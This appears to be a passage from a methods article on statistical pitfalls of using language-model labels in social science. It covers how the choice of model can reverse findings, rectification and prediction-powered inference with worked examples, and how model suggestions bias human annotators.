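Yang and Wang also repeated two published analyses with labels from eight open-weight models. One analysis was of a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays had been scored by trained people. The lessons raised these scores for writing on social studies by 0.44. With the models' scores, the estimated effect was always positive and statistically significant, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), yet Gemma 3 27B (0.65) gave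 a larger estimate of the effect.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With the crowd workers' original labels, the difference was about 24 percentage points in favour of good news. Labels from some models showed a difference in the same direction, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B showed the opposite. Gemma and GPT-OSS 120B labelled half of the news items differently.

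### How often the choice of model changes the finding

Two re-analysed studies can't show how common such reversals are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and ran them through 18 models with five to seven prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one from the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

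| Source of labels | Finds an effect where human labels show none | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error rate is the average of the rates for hypotheses where the human labels show an effect and those where they show none. The smallest models did hardly better than random labels. Even when analyses using GPT-4o's labels found the right effect, its estimated size was off by 41% on average.

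Good labelling did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed more, and neither passing the alternative annotator test nor careful prompting guaranteed a correct conclusion. A p-value close to 0.05, from either the human or the model labels, was the strongest warning sign of a wrong conclusion.

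Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that comes from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They also measured how easily someone could cheat. For 94% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. This is less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations. If 90 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. It is more worrying that, for 68% of real effects, at least one combination reversed the result.

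The study also has no human-human baseline for its accidental error rates. A second team of human labellers would have reached a different conclusion on some hypotheses, especially those with a p-value near 0.05. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be lower for current ones.

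*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports one re-analysis in which switching models reversed the sign of a coefficient, and another in which switching made little difference because the models made similar errors.

### Rectification

Rectification uses a small random sample that people have labelled to measure the model's average error, then removes that error from the estimate for all the items:

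corrected average = model's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − model label) on the labelled items

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of items people would give the top rating. People and a model both label 500 random items. People give the top rating to 20% of them, and the model gives it to 8%, all of which people also rated top. On 10,000 further items, the model gives the top rating to 9%. The model's share was 12 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 9 + 12 = 21%.

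| Estimate | Share with top rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 items | 9% | 0.3 points |
| People alone, 500 items | 20% | 1.8 points |
| Rectified | 21% | 1.5 points |

The standard error computed from the model's labels is misleading because it covers only the random variation from sampling items, not the model's consistent 12-point error. Labelling a million more items would shrink the standard error further without bringing the estimate any closer to 20%.

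The standard error of the rectified estimate is the square root of the sum of two variances. The first comes from the difference between the human and model labels, which is 1 for 12% of the sample and 0 for the rest. This difference has a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, and dividing by the 500 sampled items gives 0.000211. The second comes from the model's average on the other 10,000 items and is 0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000 = 0.000008. The standard error is therefore 0.015, or 1.5 points. With the 500 human labels alone, the variance of a label is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the standard error is 1.8 points. The researcher would need about 730 human labels to reach 1.5 points without the model.

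We can write the same estimate as the human share plus the difference between the model's two shares, 20 + (9 − 8). This form uses the model's labels only for a comparison, which suggests that the 500 sampled items had slightly fewer top ratings than the rest. The estimate therefore rises by one point.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives versions of this method for averages, quantiles and regressions, with confidence intervals that remain valid however biased the model is. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, applies the same correction item by item. In its simplest form, it gives every item a corrected label:

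corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability that a person labels the item

The last term is zero for items that nobody checked. In the example, people label 500 of 10,500 items, so each item has a 1 in 21 chance of being checked. Each of the 60 top-rated items that the model missed therefore gets a corrected label of 21, because it represents itself and about 20 similar items that nobody checked. The corrected labels add up to 2,200, which is 21% of 10,500.

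A researcher can then use the corrected labels as the outcome in a regression. If the model missed mostly top-rated items by women, most of the labels of 21 belong to women, and the gap between men and women widens. When the label is the predictor, the researcher has to correct the variance and the covariance, because compression distorts both.

### How many human labels a model saves

Using the model's labels at full weight can make an estimate worse. To avoid this, researchers can multiply the labels by a number λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the model, and when λ is 1, it is the plain correction above. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, so researchers can choose the value that gives the smallest standard error.

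With the best λ and many unlabelled items, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction r², the squared correlation between human and model labels. The reduction is 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 81% at 0.9. In the example, the correlation of 0.59 would give a reduction of about 35% with unlimited unlabelled items. The model's mean and spread no longer matter, because the human sample removes the shift and λ adjusts the scale. After rectification, the correlation is therefore the right statistic for choosing a model.

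Simulated survey respondents usually have low correlations with real ones, so they only slightly reduce the number of real answers needed. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested rectification on three survey questions, about calorie intake, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They simulated respondents with two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods, and used 100 real answers to each question for the correction. The table shows the average error in the estimated mean and the change in effective sample size, which is the number of real answers that would give the same precision.

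| Estimate | Average error, by type of simulation | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Rectified, λ = 1 | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Rectified, best λ | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

With the best λ, 100 human answers reduced the error to about 5% or less. Most of this reduction came from the human answers themselves. The chosen λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers, which is also unbiased. Adding the simulated respondents gave the same precision as about 101 to 107 human answers on average, and 114 in the best single case. With λ fixed at 1, the simulated answers added more noise than information.

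Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about calorie intake between fine-tuning the model and correcting its estimates. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because the model's errors on answers it was trained on would look too small. The error was lowest with 20% of the answers used for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. It averaged about 1.2% when at most 20% went to fine-tuning, and about 3% when at least 60% did. The researchers regard the exact split as specific to their data.

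Rectification saves more human labelling when the model is better. Lyu and colleagues steered a judge to bring its ratings closer to the human distribution. When people had labelled 10% of the items, rectification with the steered judge raised the effective sample size by 38% to 39% on two sets of chatbot ratings, while the unadjusted judge added little or made the estimate less precise. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the model's probability for every label, instead of only its top choice, also affects how precise a corrected regression is.

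Rectification makes an analysis more likely to miss real effects. Baumann and colleagues compared it with a common shortcut, which uses human labels where they exist and uncorrected model labels everywhere else. With the shortcut, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without an effect produced a false positive. One correction method reduced this rate to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it. But the corrected analyses missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often, because standard errors that reflect the real uncertainty are wider.

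Using only the human labels did best on average. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%. In theory, a well-chosen λ should never do worse than human labels alone, but researchers have to estimate λ from the same small sample, and the gain is slight when the correlation is low.

### What rectification assumes

Human annotators must label a random sample, or at least one in which every item had a known chance of selection above zero. If they label only the texts that look interesting, the model's error on those texts is weak evidence of its error on the rest. The sample must also come from the same population as the other items, and the model and prompt must stay the same. A correction estimated from last year's comments may not fit this year's, and updating the model makes the correction out of date.

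*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, but the number of labels matters more than the percentage. In the example above, 5% of 1,000 texts would be only 50 labels, and the standard error would be about 4.6 points instead of 1.5. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, DSL brought every coefficient to within about 0.02 of the result with human labels, but small samples left wide confidence intervals. Researchers should also fix the sample size in advance, because an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if they keep adding labels until the result looks clear (*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

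A single correction for the whole population can make one group's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to the calorie estimates, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Researchers who want to compare groups need human labels from each of them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes collecting more labels from the groups whose answers the model predicts worst, then weighting each label to account for the uneven sampling.

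Rectification also does not fix individual labels. In the example, the researcher knows that the model missed about 12% of the items but not which ones, and the corrected label of 21 makes sense only as part of an average. Rectification therefore does not help a teacher who needs a fair score for each essay or a moderator who needs a decision on each comment.

Rectification also treats the human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right label, so correcting towards one coder's reading only replaces the model's interpretation with that coder's. They propose calculating a range for the result instead, using disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. This is reasonable for vague concepts, but models that share a misreading will agree, and the range will then be too narrow.

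### When people see the model's labels first

To save time, researchers sometimes have people review a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels in an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, with 20 possible labels for the themes in each quote. Five crowd workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

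| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the people's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, and the 0.79 comes from the group that saw them as plain text. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions. People took longer with suggestions, 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident.

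GPT-4's suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the least common of the personal reasons for deciding about vaccination, with 4 quotes. With them, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

People may have accepted some suggestions because the suggestions were right, since it is easy to overlook one of 20 labels. But we can't check this from the reviewed labels, because the model influenced them. An F1 of 0.79 partly measures how well GPT-4 labels the quotes and partly how readily people accept its labels. Agreement between annotators also rises, since they have all seen the same suggestions.

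Such labels also undermine rectification, which depends on the difference between human and model labels. Suppose that the people in the earlier example see the model's ratings first, and accept them for half of the 60 items that they would have given the top rating but the model did not. The share of top ratings in the human labels falls from 20% to 14%, and the correction falls from 12 points to 6. The corrected estimate falls from 21% to 15%, and its standard error from 1.5 points to 1.1, so the estimate is further from the truth but looks more precise.

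The people who label the random sample should not see the model's labels until they have finished. If they have to review the model's labels instead, the design of the review matters. In a dissertation on annotation bias, Beck found that annotators correct a model's label less often when they have to supply the right answer than when they only have to flag the mistake.
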